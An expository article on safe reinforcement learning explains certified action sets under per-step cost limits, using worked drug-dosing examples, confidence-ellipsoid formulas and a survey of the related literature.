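# Safe reinforcement learning with certified action sets under uncertain costs

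## Per-step limits on cost and what the learner is given

In reinforcement learning, a program called the learner improves by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its later choices to collect more. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost, which measures the harm an action does, and a limit that the cost must not exceed. Its problems come from fields such as robotics, driving, power grids and medicine, where one bad trial can do damage that later rewards cannot make up for. The learner doesn't know in advance which actions are harmful and can learn this only from noisy measurements. One response is to restrict it to a certified action set, which contains the actions whose cost stays within the limit under every cost model that the data have not yet ruled out. The same method can also be used to restrict which tool calls a language-model agent may make.

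Suppose a doctor gives a new drug to one patient after another and chooses each dose. Higher doses treat the illness better but cause more side effects, and the doctor does not know how steeply either effect rises. The doctor wants as much benefit as possible across the trial without letting any patient's side effects exceed a fixed level. A manager faces a similar problem when setting an advertising budget without knowing how many customers the adverts will drive away. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (2021) considers a trial with several candidate drugs. Its algorithm gradually raises each drug's dose as its estimates of the safe levels improve, until it can tell which drug works best.

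### The dosing problem in formal terms

The dose is the *action*. The *state* is what the learner can observe before it acts, here the patient's test results, and a *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The benefit is the *reward* and the severity of the side effects is the *cost*; most of the theory scales both from 0 to 1. The *threshold*, written τ, is the highest cost an action may have. Because reward and cost are separate numbers, a very effective dose must still meet the same limit on side effects.

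Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, give the version on which much of the later work builds. In round t the learner receives a set of available actions, each described by a list of d numbers (its features). It picks one, x, and then observes

reward = ⟨x, θ\*⟩ + noise

cost = ⟨x, μ\*⟩ + noise

where ⟨x, μ\*⟩ means "multiply each feature by its weight and add up". The learner knows the features and τ, but neither list of weights, θ\* or μ\*. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must satisfy ⟨x, μ\*⟩ ≤ τ in every round from the first to the last.

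Suppose the drug's two features are the dose and the dose multiplied by a measure of kidney damage that runs from 0 to 1. Let the true cost weights be 0.3 and 0.4, and let τ be 0.4. A patient with healthy kidneys can take the full dose at a cost of 0.3. For a patient with the worst kidney damage, the full dose costs 0.7, so the limit permits only about 57% of it. The problem is hard only because the learner doesn't know the weights, which would let it calculate these doses directly.

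*Regret* is the total reward the learner loses compared with always taking the best action that truly meets the limit. If the best safe dose brings an average reward of 0.6 and the learner gives its first 50 patients cautious doses worth 0.4, its regret over those patients is 10. Missing out on rewards available only through unsafe actions adds no regret. Researchers look for algorithms with sublinear regret, meaning that the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round tends to zero.

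### One repeated choice, and choices that change the state

A trial in which each patient gets a single dose is a *bandit* problem, because the learner repeatedly chooses a dose and its choice for one patient does not affect the condition of the next. If the available actions or the patients' features vary from round to round, the problem is a *contextual bandit*, but the learner's choices still do not cause that variation.

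Now suppose each patient receives five weekly doses. Each dose affects the patient's condition the following week, and so the effect of the next dose. The standard model for this is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and, for each state and action, the probability of every possible next state. One complete course of treatment is an *episode*, and its number of steps, here five, is the *horizon*. For an MDP, regret is the sum over episodes of the gap between the expected total reward of the best safe policy and that of the policy the learner followed.

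Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) point out in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* that a bandit is only a very special case of an MDP, and that in general an action can meet the limit now but lead to a state in which every available action breaks it. This can't happen in a bandit, so checking each action's own cost is enough there but not in an MDP. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, give the example of a self-driving car, which has to slow down or turn well before the hazard, while it still has a safe option.

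### Three kinds of limit

A limit on cost can apply to each step, to an episode, or to a whole run. In the following example, three patients each receive five weekly doses, and all three kinds of limit are set at 0.4. The costs below are averages with the measurement noise removed.

| Patient | Cost of the five doses | Average | Sum of the excesses over 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
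| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Whole trial | | 0.37 | 1.2 |

An episode budget caps the average cost over one course of treatment. Patient A's course passes with an average of 0.28, although the third dose had a cost of 0.9, more than twice the limit. A per-step limit rejects the course because of that dose. A whole-run budget caps the average cost over the trial, which passes at 0.37 even though every dose given to patient B was too strong. Only patient C's course meets all three limits.

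Researchers score violations of a per-step limit by adding up the positive excesses, max(cost − τ, 0), as the last column shows, so a mild dose cannot cancel a harsh one. If it could, the trial would come out 0.4 below its total allowance of 6. Xiong and colleagues' main argument against episode budgets is that they allow this cancellation, because a small total can hide a large cost at one dangerous step.

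Episode budgets, which cap the expected total cost of an episode, are nevertheless one of the most popular of the seven ways of writing the limit compared in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024). They are popular because total cost has the same mathematical form as total reward, so an algorithm can optimise a weighted sum of the two. Such a cap can still be strict across training, since *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires every policy the learner runs to meet it, not only the final one.

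Whole-run budgets suit interchangeable resources such as money. In "knapsack" bandits, each action uses up part of a fixed budget, and the run stops when none is left. Some dose-finding work has the same structure. For example, *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (2020) maximises total efficacy while keeping the average toxicity over all patients under a set level. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that such budgets make the permitted actions depend on what has happened so far. If the first two patients had mild treatments, the third may get a harsh one. Under a per-step limit, the toxicity earlier patients experienced does not change how much is allowed for the next.

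The stricter per-step limit can reject a course of treatment that does less harm overall. It rejects patient A's course, even though A's total cost of 1.4 is lower than patient C's 1.5. A per-step limit of 0.4 also forbids one strong dose followed by rest, even if that is the better treatment. The limit is right for problems where a single bad step is a disaster, but it does not cap harm that builds up over many acceptable steps.

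A per-step limit can also apply to an average. One of the formulations that Wachi and colleagues list limits the expected cost at each step, averaged over all the states the policy might reach. If a policy reaches a state where its action costs 0.9 in one episode out of ten, and its action costs 0.1 in the others, its expected cost at that step is 0.18, so it meets any limit of 0.18 or more. The formulation of Pacchiano and colleagues is stricter because it applies to the action the learner takes in the round it actually faces.

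Even that version limits only the mean cost of the chosen action, not the variation around it. In *Safety by Design*, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) object that in dosing this variation grows with the dose, and they limit the realised cost instead. Their condition requires the measured toxicity to stay at or below τ with probability at least 1 − δ in each round. Suppose the full dose has a mean cost of 0.3, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1. A limit of 0.4 on the mean permits the full dose, but the measured toxicity then exceeds 0.4 in about one in six patients. With δ set at 5%, their condition allows only a dose with 73% of the full effect. Most of the literature limits the mean, so it is worth checking whether a given guarantee covers the mean or the realised cost.

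### Why the learner needs a safe starting action

A per-step limit applies from the first patient, when the learner has no data. Suppose there are two doses, one with cost 0.2 and one with cost 0.9, and the learner does not know which is which. If it must stay within a limit of 0.4 with 95% probability, whichever dose has the higher cost, it has no permissible first move, since even picking at random would exceed the limit half the time. The learner therefore has to be given at least one action already established as safe before it starts.

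Pacchiano and colleagues call this knowledge "absolutely necessary" for their problem. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) reports a matching impossibility result, proved by Bernasconi and co-authors in 2022: without further assumptions, no algorithm can combine sublinear regret with a high-probability safety guarantee, even in simple bandits. In an MDP, knowing one safe action is not enough, because the learner also needs a safe action at the next step. Shi and colleagues therefore require a known safe policy and all the states it can lead to.

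The starting action is often current practice, such as a company's existing strategy, which brings a tolerable reward at a known cost. In drug development, it is a dose that companies calculate using long-standing regulatory guidance. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005) begins with the highest dose that caused no significant increase in adverse effects in each animal species tested. It converts those doses to human equivalents, usually by body surface area, selects the dose from the most sensitive species unless another is known to be more relevant, and divides it by a safety factor that should generally be at least 10. With a factor of 10, a human equivalent dose of 8 mg/kg gives a maximum first dose of 0.8 mg/kg. The guidance covers healthy adult volunteers but not how to raise the dose afterwards, which a learning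 algorithm would do. The factor of 10 is a judgement about how far people may differ from animals, and an algorithm that starts from such a dose relies on that judgement without testing it.

Sometimes the starting action follows from the model's assumptions. Dragazis and Pacchiano assume that a dose of zero has zero cost, so it is always permissible. But zero doses provide no information, and their estimator leaves those rounds out. Learning can begin because an upper bound on the drug's toxicity is known. If no patient's mean cost at full dose can exceed 1, then in the example above the first patient can safely receive a dose with about 32% of the full effect, before any measurements.

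The *starting margin* is τ − c₀, the threshold minus the starting action's cost. A baseline with cost 0.3 under a threshold of 0.4 has a margin of 0.1, so the learner's first experiments can exceed the baseline's cost by at most 0.1. Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) show in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* that only this difference matters, because a problem whose starting action has a non-zero cost can be converted into one whose starting action has zero cost and whose threshold is τ − c₀.

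A safe starting set is necessary, but it does not guarantee that the learner can improve. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) constructs cases in which perfect knowledge of the starting set reveals nothing about any action outside it. The learner can then never safely leave that set, and its regret grows by a fixed amount every round. For example, suppose a drug known to be safe gives a reward of 0.5 per patient and an unrelated drug would give 0.9. A learner that cannot infer the second drug's toxicity from the first loses 0.4 per patient, or 400 over a thousand patients. Linear costs help because measuring a small dose gives information about a larger one.

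Pacchiano and colleagues handle unrelated actions, but only by relaxing the limit so that it holds on average over the learner's random choice. If a safe action has cost 0.1, an untested action could have a cost as high as 1, and τ is 0.4, the learner may try the untested action with probability one third. The expected cost then stays within the limit, but if the actions are drugs, a patient given the untested one could still incur a cost of 1.

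Other algorithms don't need a known safe starting action, but they allow some harm during learning. The algorithm of Xiong and colleagues treats every state as safe until the data show otherwise, the reverse of a certified set, and tries to keep the sum of excesses small. They state that zero violation is impossible in this setting. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, take the same approach and assume only that some safe policy exists from the initial state, without telling the learner which. Over K episodes their algorithm's total excess grows roughly as √K, so the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero. This may be acceptable for a warehouse robot that bumps into soft barriers, but in a drug trial the early patients would bear the harm.

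### What else the theory usually assumes

The first of several further assumptions behind certified sets is that the weights have a known maximum size. Without this bound, the drug could be arbitrarily toxic, so even a tiny dose could exceed the limit, and there would be no basis for calculating the first patient's dose.

The noise must also be sub-Gaussian, which means that large errors are at least as rare as they would be under a normal distribution of some fixed width. A moderate number of measurements is then enough to estimate the mean accurately. Bounded costs satisfy this condition automatically. Financial losses may not, because a rare invoice can be a thousand times larger than the ordinary ones, and a hundred ordinary invoices give little information about it.

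Finally, the learner gets a cost measurement after each action. In a real trial, side effects take time to appear, so dose-finding studies typically record whether a serious toxicity occurred within a fixed window after the dose, and later reactions are not recorded. Some variants have no direct cost signal. In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019), the learner never sees the constrained quantity. It infers that quantity from the ordinary losses, because both depend on the same unknown weights and a known matrix relates them.

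### A short history

Early work on safe exploration in MDPs focused on whether the learner could return to its starting point. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observed that most exploration algorithms assume every state is reachable from every other, so that any mistake can be undone. This assumption fails for a helicopter that crashes or a skier who enters a valley without a lift. They called a policy safe if the system could return to its home state with a chosen probability whenever someone recalled it. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general, so they optimised a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, and tested the method on grid worlds of up to 50 by 100 cells. They also criticised earlier methods for judging safety by the best estimate of the dynamics and ignoring the uncertainty in it, a problem that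 certified action sets also address.

Three years later, *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) dropped the changing states in return for stronger guarantees. Its algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from a "seed" set containing at least one safe decision. It assumes that similar decisions have similar outcomes, which it models with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. SafeOpt experiments inside the safe set both to find better decisions and to show that further ones are safe. It had no separate cost, but required the reward to stay above a floor. The paper tested it on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord for patients with paralysing injuries. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) took the method back to MDPs, with deterministic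 transitions, and tested it on a rover exploring an unknown map.

Amani and colleagues applied the per-step limit to linear bandits in 2019 and proved regret bounds, which the Gaussian-process work had not done. In 2021 Amani and other co-authors extended it to MDPs in which actions could be unsafe but states could not, and Shi and colleagues added unsafe states in 2023. In 2025 Roknilamouki and colleagues reported an error in the 2021 regret proof. The proof used a counting argument from unconstrained learning, where the set of available actions is fixed, but a certified set changes with the data. They repaired the proof for action sets that contain the whole straight line from the safe action to every other action, with an extra factor of about √log(1/τ) in the regret.

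## Building a certified action set from noisy costs

Before each action, the learner recalculates its certified action set from all the costs it has measured so far. For linear costs, where an action x has expected cost ⟨x, μ\*⟩, this takes five steps. Amani and colleagues followed these steps in 2019. Pacchiano and colleagues use variants of them, as do Dragazis and Pacchiano.

1. Record the action x_s and the measured cost y_s of every past round s.
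2. Fit the weights. The regularised least-squares estimate μ̂ is the list of weights that minimises the sum of the squared errors (y_s − ⟨x_s, μ⟩)² plus a penalty λ‖μ‖². It equals V⁻¹ Σ x_s y_s, where V = λI + Σ x_s x_sᵀ.
3. Draw the confidence set, which contains every μ with ‖μ − μ̂‖_V ≤ β, where β = R√(d log((1 + nL²/λ)/δ)) + √λ·S.
4. Compute the pessimistic cost of each available action, ⟨x, μ̂⟩ + β‖x‖_{V⁻¹}.
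5. Keep the actions whose pessimistic cost is at most τ.

Here n is the number of past rounds, d the number of features, I the identity matrix and log the natural logarithm. V is a d × d matrix that records how much each direction in the feature space has been tested. The norm ‖u‖_V = √(uᵀVu) gives more weight to directions with more data, while ‖x‖_{V⁻¹} is large for actions unlike those already tested.

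The builder supplies the remaining inputs. R measures the spread of the noise. It is the standard deviation for normal noise, and 0.5 is enough for costs between 0 and 1. S is a known upper bound on the length of μ\*, L is the maximum length of an action, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. The builder also picks λ, a positive number that keeps V invertible when there is little data. The penalty pulls the estimate towards zero, which tends to make costs look lower than they are, and the term √λ·S in β corrects for this.

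The confidence set is an ellipsoid centred on the estimate μ̂, narrow in well-tested directions and long in the others. The pessimistic cost in step 4 is the largest cost that any μ in the ellipsoid gives to x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ⟨x, μ − μ̂⟩ is at most ‖x‖_{V⁻¹} ‖μ − μ̂‖_V, which is at most β‖x‖_{V⁻¹}. One point on the ellipsoid's surface reaches this bound, and Dragazis and Pacchiano give a formula for it. The learner can therefore check an action with a single calculation, without searching through the possible models.

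The direction of the data matters as much as the amount. Consider again the drug whose two features are the dose and the dose multiplied by kidney damage, with true weights 0.3 and 0.4 and a threshold of 0.4. Let S be 1, R be 0.3, λ be 0.01 and δ be 0.05. The bound S alone permits doses up to 0.40 for a patient with healthy kidneys and 0.28 for one with the worst kidney damage. Suppose 100 patients with healthy kidneys each take a dose of 0.3. The limit for such patients rises to about 0.48, but the limit for the worst kidney damage stays at 0.28 because the new data contain no information about the second weight.

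Amani and colleagues avoid such gaps by starting with pure exploration. For a set number of rounds, the learner picks actions at random from those that the bound S alone shows to be safe, so that the data cover every direction. It is then pessimistic about cost and optimistic about reward, picking the action in the certified set with the highest reward under the most favorable reward model that the data still allow. Pacchiano and colleagues instead assume that the cost c₀ of the safe starting action is known exactly. The learner can then calculate the cost of the component of any action parallel to the starting action, and has to estimate only the cost of the orthogonal component.

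### Why one event covers every round

A textbook 95% interval applies to a single analysis of a sample whose design was fixed in advance. The learner instead recalculates its interval every round and chooses each action based on earlier noisy costs. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) names several earlier papers that overlooked this dependence on past noise, and proves the bound that the five steps rely on.

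The proof starts from the error of the estimate. Let η_s be the noise in round s, and let Z = Σ η_s x_s. Substituting y_s = ⟨x_s, μ\*⟩ + η_s into the formula for μ̂ gives

μ̂ − μ\* = V⁻¹Z − λV⁻¹μ\*

The length of the right-hand side, measured by ‖·‖_V, is at most ‖Z‖_{V⁻¹} + √λ·S. It remains to bound ‖Z‖_{V⁻¹} in all rounds at once. For any fixed list of d numbers u, define

M_n(u) = exp( Σ [ ⟨u, x_s⟩η_s/R − ½⟨u, x_s⟩² ] )

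M_n(u) starts at 1, and each round s multiplies it by a factor. Because the noise is sub-Gaussian, the expected value of this factor, given everything that happened before, is at most 1. This holds however the learner chose x_s, provided it chose before that round's noise arrived. The expected value of M_n(u) therefore never exceeds 1, even if the learner decides when to stop based on what it has observed so far.

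Averaging M_n(u) over lists u drawn from a normal distribution with covariance I/λ keeps this property and gives

M_n = √(det(λI)/det V) · exp(‖Z‖²_{V⁻¹}/(2R²))

Now stop at the first round in which M_n exceeds 1/δ, if there is one. A non-negative quantity with an expected value of at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ that round never comes, and for every n

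‖Z‖_{V⁻¹} ≤ R√(2 log(√(det V/det(λI))/δ))

Adding √λ·S gives the exact radius. The simpler β in step 3 follows from this radius when there are at least two features, because det V is at most (λ + nL²/d)^d.

With δ at 5%, the learner has at least a 95% chance of completing its whole run without certifying an action whose expected cost is above τ. The 5% applies to whole runs, not to individual actions. The learner can also keep using old certificates, because the same event covers all of them. It can intersect successive confidence sets so that the certified set never shrinks, and it doesn't have to recalculate every round. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues recompute their choice only when det V has grown by a fixed factor, which happens about log n times in n rounds. In one experiment, this cut computation by a factor of about 350 and left the regret similar.

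### One unknown weight

Suppose a single drug has expected cost μx at dose x, with true μ = 0.5 and threshold τ = 0.3, so the highest safe dose is 0.60. The learner knows that μ is at most S = 1 and uses R = 0.3, L = 1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

Before any data, μ could be as high as 1, so the certified set is x ≤ 0.30. The learner gives that dose to 100 patients. V is then 0.01 + 100 × 0.3² = 9.01, and the radius is

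β = 0.3 × √log(10,001/0.05) + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 1.15

Dividing by √9.01 gives an interval of ±0.38 for μ. If the estimate is 0.5, the highest μ in the interval is about 0.88, and 0.88x stays within 0.3 for doses up to 0.34. The table repeats the calculation for fewer patients, again with an estimate of 0.5 wherever there are data.

| Patients at dose 0.30 | β | Interval for μ | Limit from the data alone | Certified limit |
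|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | ±6.19 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1.04 | ±1.09 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 1.12 | ±0.53 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 1.15 | ±0.38 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

For roughly the first 55 patients, the ellipsoid is wider than the range of μ that the bound S already allows. An implementation that used the ellipsoid without S would at first certify only doses up to 0.05. The confidence set must therefore consist of the μ that satisfy both conditions.

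A hundred patients raise the limit by only 0.04, when the true limit is 0.30 higher than the starting one. The main reason is that a dose of 0.3 has an expected cost of 0.15 while the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.3, so each measurement gives little information about μ. The guarantee also slows the increase. For normal noise, a textbook 95% interval after the same 100 patients would be about ±0.20, which would allow a dose of 0.43. But that interval is valid for only one look at the data, and a learner that used it every round would have many chances to be wrong.

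With a single feature, the short formula for β gives a slightly smaller value than the proof supports. The exact radius is 1.17, which gives an interval of ±0.39 and a certified limit that still rounds to 0.34. With this radius, cutting the failure probability δ fiftyfold, from 5% to 0.1%, widens the interval by about a quarter, to ±0.49. That is enough here to bring the certified limit back to 0.30.

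The width of the interval also depends on λ. With λ = 1, a common default, the interval is ±0.59, mostly because the correction √λ·S is ten times larger, and no new dose can be certified from the 100 patients. With λ = 0.0001 the interval is ±0.42, a little wider than before because the logarithmic term is larger. The proof requires λ to be fixed before the data arrive, so the builder cannot try several values and keep the one that gives the largest set.

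### Limiting the expected cost or the realised cost

The set built so far limits only the expected cost. If the noise is symmetric, half of the patients who take a dose at the true limit of 0.60 have a cost above the threshold. The limit on realised cost that Dragazis and Pacchiano propose depends on how they model the noise. With X for the patient's features, a for the dose and ξ for the noise, they write

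cost = g(a) × (⟨X, μ\*⟩ + ξ)

where g is a known dose-response curve that rises from 0 at no dose to 1 at full dose. Because the noise sits inside the bracket, its effect grows with the dose. For sub-Gaussian noise with parameter κ, the probability that ξ exceeds κ√(2 log(1/δ)) is at most δ. The realised cost therefore stays within τ with probability at least 1 − δ if

g(a) × (⟨X, μ\*⟩ + κ√(2 log(1/δ))) ≤ τ

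Because ⟨X, μ\*⟩ is unknown, the learner uses its pessimistic value from the confidence ellipsoid. The certified set is then the interval of doses from zero to the dose at which the left-hand side of the constraint reaches τ.

The method uses one failure probability, δ′, for errors in the estimated weights and another, δ, for noise in the patient's own response. More data reduce uncertainty about the weights but not the noise. With κ = 0.3 and δ = 5%, the extra term for this noise is 0.73, which is larger than the true μ of 0.5 in the one-drug example. The next table applies the new noise model to that example, with g(a) = a and both probabilities at 5%.

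| Limit applies to | Before any data | After 100 patients | If μ were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Realised cost | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The limit on expected cost now reaches 0.48 after 100 patients, compared with 0.34 before. The difference comes from the noise model. Dividing a measured cost by g(a) gives ⟨X, μ\*⟩ + ξ at any dose, so a tiny dose is as informative as a full one. This is plausible if all the variation comes from how patients respond. But if part of it is laboratory error of a fixed size, dividing by a small g(a) magnifies that error, and the real noise at low doses is larger than the κ in the formula.

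The choice of limit depends on the same distinction. In the first version of the example, the noise did not depend on the dose. If that noise is normal with standard deviation 0.3, the measured cost exceeds 0.3 in 16% of patients who receive no drug, and no dose can bring that share down to 5%. Noise of this kind is measurement error and harms nobody, so it makes sense to limit the expected cost. If the noise is real variation in side effects, the limit should apply to the realised cost.

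The realised-cost guarantee holds for each round separately, so a δ of 5% allows the cost to exceed the threshold in about 50 of a thousand rounds. Covering all thousand rounds together would mean dividing δ by 1,000, which would lower the highest permissible dose in the example from 0.24 to 0.16 even with μ known. However, the sub-Gaussian bound has to hold for every noise distribution with the same parameter, so it is cautious for any particular one. If the noise is normal, a dose of 0.24 takes the cost over the threshold in fewer than 1% of patients, and a builder who knew the noise was normal could allow a dose of 0.30 at the same δ.

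Dragazis and Pacchiano prove a regret bound over T rounds that grows as d√T, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible dependence on d and T for linear bandits. The bound also contains the factor 1 + κ₃κ₄/τ, where κ₃κ₄ is the highest average cost a full dose could have, so a tighter threshold τ gives a larger bound. The bound does not contain δ. Regret is measured against a policy that knows the weights but must meet the same limit on realised cost, so it leaves out the reward given up by choosing a small δ.

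In their simulations, costs exceeded the threshold in 0.02% of rounds at every threshold from 0.1 to 1. A baseline that limited only the expected cost exceeded it in 24% of rounds at the lowest threshold and 13% at the highest. The baseline's design allows costs above the threshold in individual rounds, and they call a direct comparison with such a method not entirely appropriate.

They also tested the algorithm on NASA data about ageing lithium-ion batteries, with current as the dose, voltage change as the reward and temperature as the cost. They fitted a linear model to about half the data and treated the fitted weights as the truth when testing on the rest. The algorithm handled 2,048 features, but the test cannot show that battery temperatures follow a linear model, because it assumed they do.

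### Choosing a cost model

Certifying an untested action always requires an assumption about how its cost relates to the costs of tested ones. The simplest choice is to assume no relation. For this case, *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) gives confidence intervals that hold simultaneously for all rounds and actions. The width of an action's interval depends on how often the learner has tried that action, not on how long the run has lasted. With ten unrelated drugs, noise of 0.3 and δ at 5%, a drug tried 100 times has an interval of about ±0.12 around its average cost, while a drug never tried has an interval of unlimited width.

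A *Lipschitz* assumption lets the learner certify untested actions close to tested ones. The builder supplies a constant, the fastest rate at which the cost can change as the action changes. Suppose the constant is 1 and testing has shown that the cost of a dose of 0.3 is at most 0.2. The cost of a dose of 0.4 is then at most 0.3, which is the limit, so the learner can certify doses up to 0.4. Under a linear model, where the cost is μ times the dose, the same evidence shows that μ is at most 0.67 and that doses up to 0.45 are safe. The gap widens with more testing at the same dose. Unlimited data at 0.3 would raise the highest certified dose to the true 0.60 under the linear model, but only to 0.45 under the Lipschitz assumption, and to go further the learner would have to test higher doses one after another. However, the Lipschitz certificate remains valid for a drug whose side effects rise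 more steeply at higher doses, as long as they never rise faster than the constant allows.

*Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2025) builds certified sets this way for robot control. It estimates the cost at a point as a weighted average of the measurements within a fixed distance, called the bandwidth. The estimate's margin of error has two parts. The part due to noise shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of nearby measurements. The other part is needed because the neighbours' costs may differ from the cost at the point itself. It equals the Lipschitz constant times the bandwidth and does not shrink with more data. With a constant of 1 and a bandwidth of 0.05, this part always uses up 0.05 of a threshold of 0.3. A smaller bandwidth reduces this loss but leaves fewer measurements in each average.

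SafeOpt relies on Gaussian processes, which assume smoothness in another form. The builder chooses a kernel, a function that determines how strongly the costs of two actions are related based on the distance between them. The process then gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every action, and the learner certifies an action if the estimate plus a multiple of the standard deviation stays within the limit. The guarantee also requires the builder to know a bound on the cost function's norm, a measure of its roughness in the function space associated with the kernel. Baumann and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz constant is more intuitive than this norm. For example, a pharmacologist may well have a view on how steeply a drug's toxicity curve can rise, but few people could say what its norm is.

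The learner also uses the standard deviation to choose where to experiment next. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026), the learner considers the safe actions that might improve the reward or enlarge the safe set, and takes the one that most reduces its uncertainty about reward or safety, whichever is more uncertain.

A Gaussian process in its basic form becomes slow as data accumulates because it inverts a matrix with one row for each measurement. The computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times the computation. A linear model needs only the d × d matrix V and one running sum, however long the run. The method of Baumann and colleagues also avoids the inversion. In a simulation where a robot arm had to reach a point without hitting an obstacle, the method explored faster than SafeOpt, and its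 safe set stopped growing by the 60th experiment. The comparison depends on the settings chosen for each method, including a Lipschitz constant of 1.75.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) extends the idea to MDPs with a finite number of states. Its algorithm keeps three running totals for each state and updates only the totals of states near the latest measurement, so the computation per measurement does not grow with the amount of data. On simulated grids and maps of Martian terrain, the algorithm found nearly three times as many safe states as a Gaussian-process method and never entered an unsafe one. These guarantees hold only if the builder's constant is at least as large as the true one.

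Sometimes the only feedback is a label that marks an action as safe or unsafe, so there is no numerical cost to fit. This is common when people judge safety. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, assume that the probability of a "safe" label is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of known features, as in logistic regression. The learner estimates the weights, builds a confidence set around them, and certifies an action if it is safe enough under all weights in that set. The method also requires the curve's slope to stay above a positive minimum near the true weights.

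The slope condition causes difficulty in practice. For a logistic curve the slope is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a safe label. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. A cautious learner takes actions that are nearly always safe, so it works where the curve is flattest and each label gives the least information about the weights. Certification is harder still without a model, because an action needs about 300 consecutive "safe" labels before one can state with 95% confidence that it is unsafe less than 1% of the time. Measured costs, even noisy ones, are therefore worth collecting whenever possible.

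Dragazis and Pacchiano also treat the general case, in which the builder supplies a class of candidate cost functions and assumes only that it contains the true one. The learner finds the candidate that best fits the data and keeps every candidate whose squared differences from that fit, summed over all contexts seen so far, stay below a limit. For a finite class of N functions, the limit is 8κ² log(N/δ′). With 1,000 candidates, κ = 0.3 and δ′ = 5%, the limit is about 7.1. After 100 measurements in one context, the remaining candidates can differ from the best fit there by at most √(7.1/100), or about 0.27. The pessimistic cost in a new context is the highest value any remaining candidate takes there.

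How fast such a learner improves depends on the *eluder dimension* of the function class. This is roughly the length of the longest sequence of contexts in which a function's value at each context can't be predicted from its values at the earlier ones, because two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier contexts but differ on this one. For a linear model with d weights it is about d, up to a logarithmic factor, and for K unrelated actions it is K. The regret bound has one term for the reward class and one for the cost class. Each term grows with the square root of its class's eluder dimension, and the cost term is divided by τ.

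The general method allows the most freedom in describing the cost, but the learner must search for the worst remaining function before every action. With a linear model, step 4 of the procedure replaces that search with a formula, and with a finite list the learner can check each candidate. Classes such as neural networks have no comparable shortcut. If an approximate search misses the worst function, the pessimistic cost is too low, and the learner may certify an action that the guarantee does not cover.

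## How fast the certified set grows

In the one-drug example, the highest safe dose is 0.60, and giving 100 patients a dose of 0.30 raises the certified limit only to 0.34. The table below continues the calculation for larger trials, again with an estimate of 0.5 for μ. In the last column, each patient gets the highest dose the learner can certify at that point, so the doses rise as the trial goes on.

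| Patients | Certified limit, every dose 0.30 | Distance from 0.60 | Certified limit, rising doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.125 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.049 | 0.57 |
| 100,000 | 0.58 | 0.017 | 0.59 |

These figures use the short formula for β. The exact radius changes only the 0.48, which becomes 0.47.

If w is the half-width of the interval for μ, the certified limit is 0.3/(0.5 + w). Its distance from 0.60 is 0.6w/(0.5 + w), or about 1.2w when w is small. The half-width is β/√V, where V grows in proportion to the number of patients and β barely grows, so the distance shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of patients. At that rate, ten times as many patients would divide the distance by about 3.2. The actual divisor is 2.5 between the first two rows and 2.8 between the last two, and it slowly approaches 3.2. The limit never reaches 0.60 because w never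 reaches zero.

Rising doses do better because a measurement at dose x adds x² to V. The noise is the same at every dose, so the effect of μ is easier to measure at a high dose, and a dose of 0.60 gives four times as much information as one of 0.30. A learner that raises its doses along with the limit has as much information after 1,000 patients as it would after about 2,400 at a constant 0.30.

Higher doses also bring more reward. If the reward equals the dose, a learner that stays at 0.30 has a regret of 0.30 per patient, or 3,000 over 10,000 patients. With rising doses, its regret is about 150 over the first 1,000 patients and about 530 over 10,000. Regret therefore grows about three and a half times when the number of patients grows tenfold, which is close to the √T growth over T rounds in most of the proven bounds.

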